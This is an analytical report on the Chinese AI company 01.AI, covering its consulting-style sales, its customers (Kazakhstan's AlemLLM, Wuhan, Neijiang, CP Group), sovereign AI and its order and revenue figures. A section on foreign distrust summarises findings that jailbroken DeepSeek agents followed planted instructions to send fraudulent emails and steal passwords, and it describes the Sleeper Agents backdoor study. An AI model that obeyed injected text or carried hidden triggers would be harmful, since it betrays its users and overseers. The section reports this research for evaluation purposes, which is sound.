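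Lee also thinks a tender comes too late. By the time a company issues one, it has already decided what it wants, such as a customer-service agent, and suppliers can compete only on price. Meeting the chief executive earlier lets 01.AI propose tackling a bigger problem. This works less well with government customers, since Chinese public bodies generally have to put large purchases out to tender. An early meeting can still influence the tender's requirements, but it doesn't guarantee that 01.AI will win.

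### Does corporate AI reach the accounts?

Lee says that when chief executives tell him about their new agents, he asks how the agents have affected the company's financial results, and he usually gets an awkward silence. He concludes that most corporate AI never affects those results because companies use it for marginal tasks.

A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey partly supports him. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Of these, 37% said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Only 6% both attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant.

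Many respondents outside the 37% had also benefited from AI, in ways that a company's total profit does not show. Four in five respondents said AI had made them more productive, and half said it helped them make better decisions. Service operations, such as answering customers, were among the three functions where respondents most often reported lower costs. Lee dismisses AI customer-service agents because they may replace only ten employees. If each employee costs 150,000 yuan a year, that saves 1.5 million yuan, which is worth having but is only 0.15% of the profit of a company that earns a billion.

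The survey also fits Lee's view of leadership. The most successful 6% were twice as likely as the others to say their senior leaders showed real commitment to AI projects. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how they worked, compared with a quarter of the rest. They were also more likely to have a knowledge graph or a similar layer of definitions over their data, the kind of software 01.AI sells.

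This is weak evidence that a committed chief executive causes the profit. Only 92 people were in the successful group, they judged both their leaders and their results, and leaders may simply become more committed once AI starts to pay. McKinsey also sells advice to chief executives, so it has the same commercial interest as 01.AI in telling them to take charge. The survey does not single out 01.AI's customers, and Lee has published no comparable figures for them.

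### Prices

01.AI sells separate subscriptions to its platform and its applications. It has not published its subscription prices, consulting fees or engineers' daily rates. A customer comparing suppliers would also need to know how long the subscription runs and whether it includes installation, updates and replacement of the model.

Lee told Huxiu that 01.AI's consulting costs less than McKinsey's and that 01.AI also builds the system, whereas a traditional consultancy delivers a plan. The price comparison is vague, because consulting fees depend on the size of the team and the length of the job, but it does show that Lee is aiming for the budget companies spend on strategy advice. 01.AI may seem cheaper to a chief executive used to paying for that advice than to an IT department used to buying software.

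Lee gave the Financial Times a second account of how 01.AI gets paid, saying that the consulting fee only recovers costs and that "if there's no business outcome, then we don't get paid any more". Under a normal subscription, by contrast, the customer pays every year whether or not profits rise. A contract could combine a modest subscription with a bonus for good results, but 01.AI has not said whether its contracts do.

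Payment by results is attractive to a customer who doubts the software, but it depends on a difficult measurement. A simple version is

fee = F + s × (Y − B),

where F is the fixed fee, Y is the result, B is the result that the two sides would have expected without the software, and s is the supplier's share of any improvement. Suppose sales rise from 1 billion yuan to 1.08 billion and 01.AI receives 10% of the improvement. If the contract sets B at last year's sales, the variable part of the fee is 8 million yuan. If the whole market grew by 5%, a fairer B is 1.05 billion and the fee is 3 million. The customer would pay the other 5 million for growth that had nothing to do with the software. Agreeing on B is even harder for a system that supports executive decisions, because nobody knows what the chief executive would otherwise have done.

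Lee expects China to lag behind the United States in business use of AI because Chinese companies are unwilling to pay American-style subscription fees. He told 钛媒体 that customers in 01.AI's foreign markets know less about AI but are clearly more willing to subscribe. He thinks China's business market will take off only when chief executives take AI seriously, companies pay for results instead of choosing the lowest bid, the measurable benefits grow and installation becomes much cheaper, according to Huxiu, but not all of this had happened by June.

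### Forward-deployed engineers

Palantir made the job title "forward-deployed engineer" well known. An ordinary software engineer works from a written specification, whereas a forward-deployed engineer goes to the customer to find out what the specification should be. At a factory, for example, the engineer might learn that a planner always keeps back some stock for one old customer. This rule isn't in any manual, but delivery recommendations that don't account for it will annoy both the planner and the customer. The engineer writes the rule into the ontology, tests the result with the people who do the work, and corrects it.

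Lee regards the need for such engineers as an advantage in smaller foreign markets. He told 钛媒体 that American suppliers can earn more by sending an engineer to a customer such as General Electric, so they neglect many countries where companies need help even with basic agents. 01.AI faces a similar choice on a smaller scale, since an engineer in Kazakhstan cannot also work in Wuhan. It must also support local languages, and Lee mentioned work on English, Kazakh and Serbian.

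In the long run, the value of these engineers depends on whether they find needs that many customers share. If many factories need a way to reserve stock for particular customers, 01.AI can build the feature once and sell it repeatedly, but if the planner's rule is useful only in that factory, the company has just sold some labour. Lee says this shift to repeatable products has already happened on a larger scale. 01.AI began with industry-specific work, such as helping a mining company increase its reserves or reducing deaths among farmed chickens. It then found that chief executives in every industry had similar problems managing their companies, and it built its applications around those.

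### Can custom work become a product?

Lee's case rests largely on AI coding. According to 智东西, he says AI writes 90% of the code at 01.AI. He told Huxiu that a supplier no longer has to sell everyone the same product, and that tailoring software to each customer may itself become the way to grow. He also expects the applications to greatly reduce the time engineers spend with each customer. He compares the process to Windows, which may have started as solutions to separate problems and became one system, though he does not claim 01.AI has reached Microsoft's level.

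Critics reply that each job still needs people on site. Huxiu's July commentary argues that 01.AI's work is hard to reuse and that the company may end up like China's earlier AI companies, which had good algorithms and big customers but spent years on customisation, acceptance tests and collecting payment. SenseTime, one of the best known of these, lost 4.3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 3.8 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to 01.AI, since SenseTime also spent heavily on research and computing, which 01.AI has cut back. It is harder to dismiss the other Huxiu article's narrower point that customers keep adding requests during a project, which raises the cost of delivering it.

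Both sides can be right about coding and still disagree about the total cost, because coding is only part of the job. If coding takes up a share f of the work and AI makes it k times faster, the project needs

(1 − f) + f/k

of the original effort. With coding at 30% of the work and ten times faster, the project still needs 73% of the effort. With coding at 70%, it needs only 37%. The rest goes on interviewing staff, getting access to data, settling definitions and training users, and 01.AI has not published how its engineers divide their time. Cheap coding may also encourage customers to ask for more changes, which would use up some of the saving.

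AI coding tools also help customers do without 01.AI. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it themselves with these tools. Among the most successful users of AI, the share was nearly half. These companies have committed leaders and money to spend, much like the ones Lee is looking for. Many of 01.AI's customers in traditional industries have fewer programmers and will find this harder, at least for now.

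The number of engineer-days that each new customer needs would largely settle whether 01.AI is a product company or a consultancy. The comparison has to use the same application at companies of similar size and include support after installation, or a supplier could make installation look quick by finishing the work later. A fall from 1,000 days for the first manufacturer to 300 for the tenth, for example, would show that 01.AI is turning custom work into a product, whereas a fall to only 900 would show that it is a consultancy with good tools. Renewals after the engineers have left would also show whether customers value the software or the people who came with it. Huxiu expects stock-market investors to ask for similar evidence, including how much revenue comes from products and how much of each delivery 01.AI can reuse.

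The answer also determines how fast the company can grow. If it has 100 forward-deployed engineers and each installation takes five of them for six months, it can complete 40 installations a year and would need between 5 and 11 years to reach 200 to 450 customers. If each installation takes two engineers for two months, the same 100 can complete 300 a year and would need a year and a half at most. 金融界's *零一万物拟2027赴港IPO，李开复明确表态，满足条件就上市不追高估值* (2026), a machine-written news digest, reports that Lee conceded in August that his business could not grow as explosively as consumer products or paid access to models, but argued that business customers are more loyal.

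### Dependence on Lee

Customers often agree to a first meeting because they know who Lee is. He had advised several governments before he founded 01.AI, and he told Huxiu that this gave them a reason to trust him. Huxiu's July commentary compares the company to a consultancy built around one famous partner, whose clients may be buying the partner's reputation and may leave with the partner. Such a firm is slow to develop skills that don't depend on that partner.

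At a launch event in July, someone asked Lee what 01.AI would have left without him. IT168's *零一万物发布会直击* (2026) reports that he said he was in very good health. He added that he made the first approach to customers and looked after key accounts, which did not take much of his time, and that his team could already win orders by itself and was winning a growing share of them.

The second reply is hard to reconcile with a year of flights to Central Asia, the Middle East, South-East Asia, Europe and Africa. The third matters more, but Lee gave no figures, and the result depends on whether one counts contracts or their value. For example, if the team won 16 contracts at 5 million yuan each and Lee won four at 100 million each, the team would have won 80% of the contracts but only 17% of their value.

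A more useful figure would be the share of order value from customers who signed without meeting him. Even that would understate his influence, because some chief executives contact 01.AI after reading his books or seeing him at a product launch. It would also help to know how often the team closes deals of similar size with and without him, and how many customers who now deal only with the team renew.

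01.AI is trying to delegate more. Lee has started appointing "directly responsible individuals", who run a piece of business and can make decisions across the normal hierarchy. The company has also set up a bonus pool for valuable projects, with awards starting at a million yuan and no upper limit, according to Huxiu. Lee told 钛媒体 in July that he had just approved the first awards under the new incentive plan and would choose the company's first partners within six to nine months.

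## Customers in China and abroad

01.AI has named few of the organisations it works with: two Chinese cities, a Thai food group, Kazakhstan and the American chip maker AMD. Some of these are more partners than customers. 01.AI has not published the value of any of the deals.

### Wuhan and Neijiang

When Huxiu asked Lee in June 2026 how orders had grown from 500 million yuan to 1.5 billion, his Chinese examples were Wuhan, a city of more than 13 million people, and Neijiang, a much smaller city in Sichuan. Both are carrying out the central government's "AI Plus" policy, which promotes AI throughout the economy. Lee said the cities get a platform for building agents, installation on local machines, and help promoting the system to local state-owned and private companies. This promotion also introduces 01.AI to new customers.

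Neijiang is the better documented of the two. Caijing's *零一万物携手四川内江启用数智产业基地* (2026), which carries a notice that it is company publicity, reports that 01.AI and the Neijiang High-tech Zone opened an industrial base on 25 November. A local 01.AI subsidiary runs the base, which offers companies a shared platform with tools for building agents, training models, labelling and exchanging data, and blocking unsafe content. It also has specialised applications, including a model for the semiconductor industry and assistants for managing suppliers and studying competitors. 01.AI says it studied more than 20 local companies first. Lee considers his main products unsuitable for smaller firms, but sharing the platform could bring them in.

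Seven companies signed agreements to move into the base in Neijiang. They include an intellectual-property firm and an operator of business parks, and four have Beijing, Shanghai or Fujian in their names. They seem to be mainly suppliers, so the agreements are not evidence that the city's manufacturers are buying AI. The head of one district invited 01.AI to advise local companies in new energy and materials, but that is not yet a contract.

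It is also unclear who pays whom. The high-tech zone built the base jointly with 01.AI, so the zone may have bought software, provided premises, or both. A tender notice would show the price and what the supplier had to deliver, but none naming 01.AI has surfaced for either city. Lee cited Neijiang in June, five months before the base opened, so his citing it is little evidence of how much the city had received.

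Less is known about the Wuhan project. 智东西 places it in Hanjiang Bay, in the Qiaokou district, and describes it as an AI industrial base like Neijiang's. The city has good reason to want one because, according to Huxiu, it has chip makers, plenty of computing power and many places to use AI, but few companies that develop models or agents. By October 2026 the city counted 22,000 agents in 5,700 uses. 01.AI has not said how many of them it built. The total is also a poor measure of progress, since an agent that books meeting rooms counts as much as one that schedules a factory.

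Hangzhou may become the third such city. 智东西 reports that the city will open its industries to 01.AI's projects under the investment agreement of October 2026. Any orders from companies that Hangzhou owns would be weaker evidence of demand than orders from customers with no stake in 01.AI.

### The poultry venture with CP Group

CP Group is a Thai conglomerate and one of the world's largest producers of animal feed and poultry. Huxiu reports that CP Group has formed a joint venture with 01.AI, called Wanfeng Zhineng (万蜂智能), to use AI to improve the financial results of chicken and egg farms. The partners' shares, the capital they put in, the farms involved and the results are unpublished.

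Lee told Huxiu that traditional industries often don't understand AI and that 01.AI may not understand their business at first either. A joint venture suits that situation because CP knows how to run a farm and both partners gain if the farm does better. But 01.AI also shares the risk, which it would not do under an ordinary software contract.

Results are much easier to measure in poultry farming than in a chief executive's office. Suppose CP has 100 similar chicken houses with 20,000 birds each and uses the software in 50 of them, chosen at random. If 5% of the birds die in the houses without the software and 4% in the houses with it, the software saves 200 birds per house, or 10,000 in all. CP would have a first result after one batch, which takes about six weeks for meat chickens.

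### Kazakhstan

01.AI's best-documented foreign work is in Kazakhstan. In June 2026 Huxiu mentioned only a national large-model project there. Four months later 智东西 and Caijing named the Kazakh-language model AlemLLM and a national AI platform for schools. The project Huxiu mentioned is therefore almost certainly AlemLLM.

NITEC, Kazakhstan's state IT company, describes AlemLLM as the country's largest model, intended for complex analysis, text generation and government services. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 247 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active per token. NITEC also lists two smaller models, KazLLM and Sherkala, and says both use Meta's Llama 3.1 architecture. It gives only the general type of architecture for AlemLLM.

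AlemLLM's size suggests that it is not just a fine-tuned copy of a familiar Chinese model. The closest match is Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which also has 22 billion active parameters but 12 billion fewer in total. Adding Kazakh words to the vocabulary would not explain the gap. Each new token in a model of that width needs about 8,200 weights, so even 100,000 new tokens would add only 0.8 billion. The developers either changed the Qwen model more thoroughly or started from a different one, possibly one of 01.AI's own.

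It is also hard to tell how much of the work 01.AI did. 智东西 says the company took part in the development, while Caijing says it worked with local partners. Either description could mean training the model, preparing the data or advising the people who did that work.

The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Expands Artificial Intelligence Network* reported in October 2025 that AlemLLM was publicly available and that universities, government agencies and the IT community were using it. Its public availability makes it the easiest of 01.AI's projects to check, since anyone who reads Kazakh can compare its answers with those of other models.

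The school platform is at an earlier stage. Dobler (2026), in *Was will Chinas KI in Kasachstans Schulen?*, links 01.AI to a pilot in ten rural schools. El.kz's *How AI to be integrated into Kazakhstan's schools* describes the official plan. The pilot started on 1 September 2026 with fourth-grade classes in Kazakhstan's Kyzylorda and Pavlodar regions. It covers native language, mathematics, digital literacy and the basics of AI. The platform is meant to give each pupil personal assignments, track the results and warn the teacher when a child falls behind.

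The ten schools are small and have few staff. If each has ten fourth-graders, the first stage reaches about a hundred children. El.kz gives a target of 50 schools by November and another 300 by May 2027, while Caijing says the platform will expand to 500 in 2027. Both can be right if more schools join in the autumn of 2027. Kazakhstan has nearly 8,000 schools, so even 500 would be about 6%.

Kazakhstan also buys from an American supplier, OpenAI, for the same schools. According to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education*, teachers and other staff will receive at least 165,000 licences a year for three years. Euronews (2026) reports that more than 100,000 teachers already have access. OpenAI's product mainly helps teachers with their own work, whereas the new platform sets work for pupils. The two do not compete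 directly yet, but they easily could, since a teacher can ask ChatGPT to write exercises for a pupil who is behind.

Lee sits on Kazakhstan's council for AI development, and Huxiu describes him as leading 01.AI's work there in that capacity. The seat gives him good access to the president and ministers, but it is also a conflict of interest, because he advises the government on AI while his company sells AI to it. The usual remedy is for the adviser to stay out of decisions about his own company's contracts, but 01.AI has not said whether Lee does so.

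### The computing node with AMD

Huxiu's June commentary also briefly mentions that 01.AI and AMD launched a computing node, and counts it as part of 01.AI's foreign business. The node is a server, or a small group of servers, with the software already installed. AMD supplies the hardware, so it is not a customer, and 01.AI has not named any buyers.

The product makes sense for customers that run models on their own servers. 01.AI has not said which chip the node uses, but a server with eight of AMD's 192 GB MI300X chips has 1,536 GB of memory, nearly twice the roughly 805 GB that DeepSeek-R1 needs. Most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips first and can need extra work to run well on AMD's. A foreign ministry or a mining company would probably rather pay someone else to do that work.

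### Customers without names

01.AI describes its other customers only in general terms.

| Description | What 01.AI has said about the work |
|---|---|
| Leading international energy company | It has gained practical experience in the company's business |
| Multinational insurance group | The same |
| Large Asian manufacturer | It is developing parts of Boss AI jointly with the company, under a confidentiality agreement |
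| Leading Chinese investment firms | They use or are testing Investment Officer AI |
| State-owned investment company | A manager presented it as a case in Neijiang |
| International logistics company | The same |
| Maker of new-energy vehicles | The same |

The vehicle maker and the Asian manufacturer may be the same customer. In Neijiang, 01.AI said it and its partners had made progress on fault warnings for energy equipment and on answering insurance questions in several languages. That work would suit the energy company and the insurer, but Caijing does not link it to either.

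Business customers often insist on confidentiality, particularly when a supplier can read records of their management meetings. As a result, outsiders can't ask these companies whether the software works. A serious buyer could ask 01.AI to arrange a private call with one of them, preferably one where 01.AI's engineers are no longer on site.

### Is half the business abroad?

The claim that about half of 01.AI's business is outside China comes from Lee's July 2026 interview with Bloomberg. Hong Kong Economic Journal reports the figure as about half of revenue, from markets including Europe and Asia. The Next Web reports it as roughly half of the "business" and adds South America to the markets. The share of foreigners among the chief executives Lee had met was also about half, but that is a separate figure.

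Whether "half" refers to revenue or orders makes a sixfold difference. Half of 01.AI's 2025 revenue of 250 million yuan would be 125 million, while half of the 1.5 billion yuan of orders it had reported by May 2026 would be 750 million.

The named projects show that 01.AI has foreign business, but they cannot confirm the share. Only Kazakhstan is clearly a foreign customer. Lee has said that adapting an open model for a country may cost a few million dollars. If Kazakhstan paid $5 million for AlemLLM, that would be about 36 million yuan, or 5% of 750 million. The school platform would add to this, and servers could add much more. Most of the 750 million would still have to come from customers 01.AI has not named, such as the energy company and the insurer.

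The answer also depends on what counts as foreign. CP Group is Thai but has large farming operations in China, so 01.AI could classify work for the joint venture either way. Europe's status is also unclear. Lee has said that it is not a priority, but he has mentioned work on the Serbian language and regularly meets chief executives in Switzerland. Part of the explanation may be that neither Serbia nor Switzerland is in the EU.

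A share of half seems plausible. Lee told Huxiu that the Chinese market was definitely harder to break into, and one large foreign contract could change the figure considerably in a company this size. A Hong Kong listing should settle the question, because international accounting rules require listed companies to separate domestic from foreign revenue. They must also disclose how much they earn from any customer that accounts for 10% or more of total revenue, although they can leave out the customer's name.

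### Sovereign AI

With sovereign AI, a country or organisation controls its own models, data and computing. Lee explained the idea most fully in an interview with the Capgemini Research Institute, the research arm of a French consulting company, published as *开源是实现主权AI的第三条路* (2026). He said companies in many countries worry that a foreign developer will train its general models on their confidential data. He also thinks a model tends to carry the values of the country that trained it. For example, he said some Islamic countries need answers on same-sex marriage, alcohol and religion that differ from those of an American model.

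People in Kazakhstan make similar arguments. ISSAI (2026), the institute that developed KazLLM, calls language models "foundational digital infrastructure" and says they are used in education, public services and national security. A student there told The Times of Central Asia that foreign models were incredible but had learned mostly from Western culture and literature. President Tokayev worries more about falling behind. Kwan quotes him as saying that AI has drawn a line between countries that will move into the future and those that will not.

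Lee sees three ways for a country to respond. It can rent a closed American model and accept less control, or train its own from scratch, which he thinks few countries outside the US and China can do successfully. He recommends the third way, which is to take an open-weight model and continue its training on local language, values and rules. He compares this to adding toppings to a frozen pizza instead of growing the wheat. He says this approach costs a few million dollars instead of hundreds of millions.

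His estimate is easy to believe as far as computing is concerned. DeepSeek reported that pre-training V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, took 2.66 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. The work grows roughly in proportion to the active parameters and the number of tokens. KazLLM's developers used about 150 billion tokens, so the same amount of text for a model with 22 billion active parameters would take about

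2.66 million × (22 / 37) × (0.15 / 14.8) ≈ 16,000 chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, that comes to $32,000. A real project would need several attempts, and most of the budget would go to collecting clean text and paying fluent speakers to write and check examples. The figure of hundreds of millions used for comparison is right only if it includes staff, failed experiments and buying the chips, since V3's own pre-training run cost only a little over $5 million at the same hourly price.

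A government could hire its own engineers to do this, or ask an American or European company. 01.AI's advantages are that it has trained models from scratch, builds on free models and will send people to countries that larger suppliers neglect. In September 2026 Lee said this was the best time for Chinese AI companies to expand abroad, provided they could also offer language skills, work across cultures and give advice (观点新媒体, *李开复：现在是中国AI企业出海最好时机*). A buyer that does not want to depend on Washington may also want a Chinese supplier, especially if it can keep American ones.

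Kazakhstan uses AI from several suppliers. It has two models based on Meta's Llama, OpenAI licences for its teachers, and AlemLLM, which 01.AI helped to develop. Its national computing centre, alem.cloud, runs on Nvidia chips, which required an American export licence when the centre opened in 2025. Kazakhstan can keep using AlemLLM whatever 01.AI does, but it cannot replace the chips without help from abroad. No country of its size controls the whole AI supply chain, but using several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to cut Kazakhstan off.

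Sovereignty also gives power to the government, not necessarily to the people who use the model. A ministry that can correct a foreign model's mistakes about Kazakh history can also remove true answers it dislikes. This matters most in schools, because a ten-year-old is unlikely to notice what the software leaves out.

### Why some foreign buyers avoid Chinese models

Lee has ruled out the American market because buyers there remain wary of Chinese software, The Next Web reports. Other governments have restricted DeepSeek. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia banned its products from government devices the following month. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app from February to April. The Czech Republic banned DeepSeek from its public administration in July.

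Most of these measures targeted DeepSeek's app and online service, which send users' questions to servers in China. The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning explicitly exempted DeepSeek's open models if the code was available for review and they ran locally without contacting the company's servers, an arrangement very close to what 01.AI sells.

Customers find it harder to avoid American measures by changing where the model runs. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.AI, on its Entity List, saying that the company was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu said this had no factual basis. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to a listed company, which the government usually refuses. The listing does not stop anyone from downloading Zhipu's GLM models, so 01.AI's customers can still use them. But a bank with a branch in New York may choose not to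 use them, to avoid having to explain the choice to a regulator.

01.AI itself would be in serious trouble if the US listed it. AMD would then need a licence to supply it, and foreign customers with American chips might hesitate to give its engineers access to them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also warned companies about the possible consequences of allowing American chips to be used to train or run Chinese models. This was not a general ban, but a government that needs American approval for its next shipment of chips has good reason to take it seriously.

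In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it ran on its own servers. When testers used a common trick to get round safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. In the simulations, the misled agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones.

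The centre is part of a government that wants American models to win, and the versions it tested are now more than a year old. Neither fact is a good reason to dismiss the results, because the weights are public and anyone can repeat the tests. A customer should repeat them on the version that 01.AI proposes to install.

### What local installation solves

01.AI responds to foreign distrust by installing everything on the customer's machines, so no data has to cross a border. In the Chinese summary of his November 2025 Bloomberg interview, Lee says that adapting open models and installing them privately protects customers' data sovereignty. Private installation addresses some concerns well but does little about others.

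| Worry | Does local installation help? |
|---|---|
| Data may reach China | Yes, if the network blocks outgoing connections and the supplier's staff have no remote access |
| The supplier may withdraw the model | Yes, the installed weights keep working |
| The model may give slanted political answers | No, but further training can help |
| Planted text may mislead an agent | No, but strict permissions limit the damage |
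| The model may contain a hidden flaw | No, and testing may miss it |
| The US may penalise the supplier | No |
| The buyer's rules may exclude Chinese products | Only if the rules exempt local models |

The first worry, that data will reach China, is behind most of the restrictions on DeepSeek, and 01.AI has a strong answer to it. A model cannot send data by itself, but the software around it and people with access can. If an engineer in Beijing opens a customer record on a server in Munich to fix a fault, European regulators treat that as a transfer of data to China. A careful customer would have the engineer work on site, remove personal data from error reports and check each update before installing it. Chinese law also obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so the customer is safer if 01.AI has no access than if it has access and promises not to use it.

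Slanted answers come from a model's weights, so a customer who installs the model gets them too. Lee's argument that models reflect their makers' values applies to Chinese models as much as to American ones. Further training can reduce the problem. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions that the original avoided. Perplexity first had to identify about 300 censored topics, and a customer in Kazakhstan or Serbia would need a different list.

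Political references in a prompt can also affect a model's work on nonpolitical tasks. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time with ordinary prompts, but 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended it. A company that tested the model only with neutral prompts would not have found the difference.

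Deliberate sabotage would be even harder to detect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, including fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.AI has planted anything similar, and an American developer could do it too. But 01.AI cannot prove that a model it did not train is free of such sabotage. The risk hardly matters to a chicken farm, but a defence ministry or power grid operator could reasonably refuse to take it.

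## Orders, revenue and costs

01.AI is a private company and has not published full accounts. Only a few totals are public, most of them from May to July 2026. In May, Huxiu printed Lee's speech to staff on 01.AI's third anniversary, along with the company's first figures for 2025.

| Figure | Amount | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | A little over 100 million yuan | Lee, January 2025 |
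| Orders, 2025 | 500 million yuan | Huxiu, May 2026 |
| Audited revenue, 2025 | 250 million yuan | Huxiu, May 2026 |
| Orders by May 2026 | Over 1.5 billion yuan | Huxiu, May 2026 |
| Target for orders in 2026 | 1.5 to 2 billion yuan | Lee's speech, May 2026 |
| Share of the 1.5 billion from annual subscriptions | Nearly half | Huxiu's June commentary |
| Yearly wage bill | 200 to 300 million yuan | Industry estimate in Huxiu's June commentary |
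| Staff | About 240 | Hong Kong Economic Journal, July 2026 |

01.AI's revenue more than doubled in the year after it gave up very large models, a good result for a company many people expected to collapse. The revenue figure is the only one for 2025 or 2026 that Huxiu describes as audited.

### The 1.5 billion yuan of orders

The order total for 2026 is much less certain. Huxiu's introduction to the speech reports that orders had already passed 1.5 billion yuan. That seems inconsistent with the speech, in which Lee told staff that they had to win contracts worth 1.5 to 2 billion yuan that year. At the end of October, 金融界's *杭州国资数亿元入局，李开复的零一万物加速冲刺IPO* (2026) still described 1.5 billion yuan as the company's goal for 2026, citing earlier reports.

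Huxiu also wrote that orders had "doubled" to more than 1.5 billion, although that is three times the 2025 figure. "Doubled" may describe only the new orders, if the total includes the 500 million from 2025 and 01.AI has signed another billion since, but this is a guess. The total might instead include framework agreements, in which a customer states what it intends to buy without committing to an amount.

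The promotional article *李开复：不止于“中国版Palantir”，零一万物想重新定义企业AI服务的边界* (贝隆, 2026) reports that Lee told Bloomberg in July that orders had grown three- to fourfold from the previous year. Three to four times 500 million is 1.5 to 2 billion, the same as the target range, so Lee may have meant the total he expected for the whole year rather than orders already received. The calculations below use 1.5 billion, which may be too high.

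### How an order becomes revenue

An order is a customer's promise to pay. Under international accounting rules, which Hong Kong follows closely, a supplier can record revenue only when it delivers what it promised. If a contract contains several promises, the supplier has to price each one and record the revenue from each separately.

In a hypothetical example, a city signs a contract worth 30 million yuan on 1 April 2026. The price includes 3 million for consulting, 9 million for adapting and installing the software, and 18 million for a three-year subscription. The consulting ends in June. The city accepts the installed system after testing on 31 December, and the subscription starts the next day. 01.AI would record revenue of 12 million yuan in 2026 and 6 million in each of the next three years. If the city found faults and accepted the system a month later, revenue for 2026 could fall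 to 3 million, even though the engineers had done nearly all the work.

Under some contracts, the supplier can record revenue from custom work as the work progresses, for instance if a customer who cancels would have to pay for the finished part. Under others, it must wait until the customer accepts the work. Two suppliers that do the same work can therefore report the revenue in different years because their contracts are worded differently.

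On-premises deployment also complicates the recording of subscription revenue. A supplier that runs software in its own cloud normally records the fee month by month. If it installs a copy on the customer's machines, it usually records the price of the licence as soon as the customer can use the software, and spreads only the fee for support and updates. If the licence accounts for 12 million of the 18 million yuan in the example, 01.AI would record 12 million on the first day and 2 million a year for support. Its revenue would jump in the first year and drop in the second, even though the customer had not cancelled anything. The supplier cannot record the licence up front if the software would soon be useless without updates, and a supplier of language models might be able to argue that its models age fast enough to qualify for this exception.

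Tax accounts for a small part of the gap between orders and revenue. Chinese contract prices usually include value-added tax, which companies exclude from revenue. At the 6% rate for most services, orders of 500 million yuan would produce at most 472 million yuan in revenue.

Hardware makes a bigger difference. A supplier that buys servers and resells them at its own risk records the full price as revenue, while one that only arranges the sale records just its commission. If a supplier resells 60 million yuan of servers at a 5% margin as part of a 100 million yuan contract, the servers make up 60% of the revenue but leave only 3 million yuan for other expenses. 01.AI has sold Wanzhi together with hardware but has not said what share of its orders is hardware.

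### What 2026 revenue could be

The length of 01.AI's contracts is not public. If the company earned the 1.5 billion yuan evenly from 1 July 2026, revenue in each year would be as follows, in millions of yuan.

| Contracts run for | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 750 | 750 | 0 | 0 |
| Two years | 375 | 750 | 375 | 0 |
| Three years | 250 | 500 | 500 | 250 |

The same orders can therefore triple the company's revenue in 2026 or leave it flat. At least half of the 2025 orders had not yet become revenue when that year ended. This remaining work, worth at least 250 million yuan before tax and cancellations, would add to revenue in every case unless the 1.5 billion already includes it.

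Huxiu's June commentary estimates that the 1.5 billion yuan of orders would produce 700 to 800 million yuan of revenue, much of it in later years. The estimate applies the 2025 ratio of revenue to orders, which was 50%. That ratio is a poor guide because it depends heavily on how fast the company is growing. If every order took exactly a year to become revenue and orders doubled each year, revenue would always be half of the same year's orders, even though the company would eventually earn the full value of every order. With the same one-year delay, 01.AI's 2026 revenue would be 500 million yuan, the value of its 2025 orders.

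### Are half the orders recurring?

Huxiu reported in a June commentary that nearly half of 01.AI's orders are annual subscriptions, which would be unusual because most Chinese suppliers of business AI still sell one-off projects. Lee similarly told his staff that the company's growth came from recurring revenue with high margins and frequent repeat purchases.

Accounting rules don't define recurring revenue, so each company can decide what to include. Huxiu's source could have meant that customers have agreed to pay half of the 1.5 billion yuan, or 750 million, each year, which would make 01.AI's subscription business large. The source could also have meant that 750 million yuan is the total value of three-year subscriptions, which would be only 250 million a year.

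When Lee spoke in May, it was also early to discuss repeat purchases, because few customers could have used Wanzhi for a full year and then decided whether to renew. 01.AI launched the platform in March 2025 and announced its applications for executives in July 2026. Some customers may have bought more software in the meantime, which is encouraging, but such sales are easier to make while engineers are still on site.

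Government projects, such as the ones in Wuhan and Neijiang that Lee described to Huxiu, are a particularly hard case. A city that signs a three-year contract will pay for three years on the basis of a single decision to buy. China's rules on government purchases of services normally limit contracts to a year, but allow up to three where the need and the funding are stable. When the contract ends, the city has to find the money again and may have to hold a new tender.

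Much of the work also happens only once. Suppose a city signs a three-year contract for 90 million yuan, of which 60 million is for servers and installation. The remaining 30 million is for the subscription, or 10 million a year. Dividing the whole contract by three would give 30 million a year, three times the recurring revenue. To count as recurring, the fee should continue after installation, and customers should have a record of renewing it. 01.AI has not published a renewal rate.

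Lee hopes some customers will go further. He told staff that working closely with a customer leads first to long-term subscriptions and then to profit-sharing joint ventures. Income from these ventures would be harder to see in 01.AI's accounts. With a minority stake, the company would normally report its share of the profit on a separate line and count none of the venture's sales as revenue.

01.AI gave up one source of income in September 2026, when its public model platform stopped offering trials and paid access to models, according to TechNode. The loss was probably small, since business customers already supplied about 70% of revenue in 2024. The decision fits Lee's remark to Bloomberg, which 贝隆 quotes, that 01.AI is not a "token factory" and will not grow fiftyfold. But he predicted that orders would at least double every year for the next few years.

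### Costs and the break-even date

If the estimate in Huxiu's June commentary is right, 01.AI's current wage bill alone is about as much as the company earned in 2025. Its wage bill in 2025 was probably lower, because the company has been hiring. In May, Lee told an audience of more than 200 employees that 80 of them were new.

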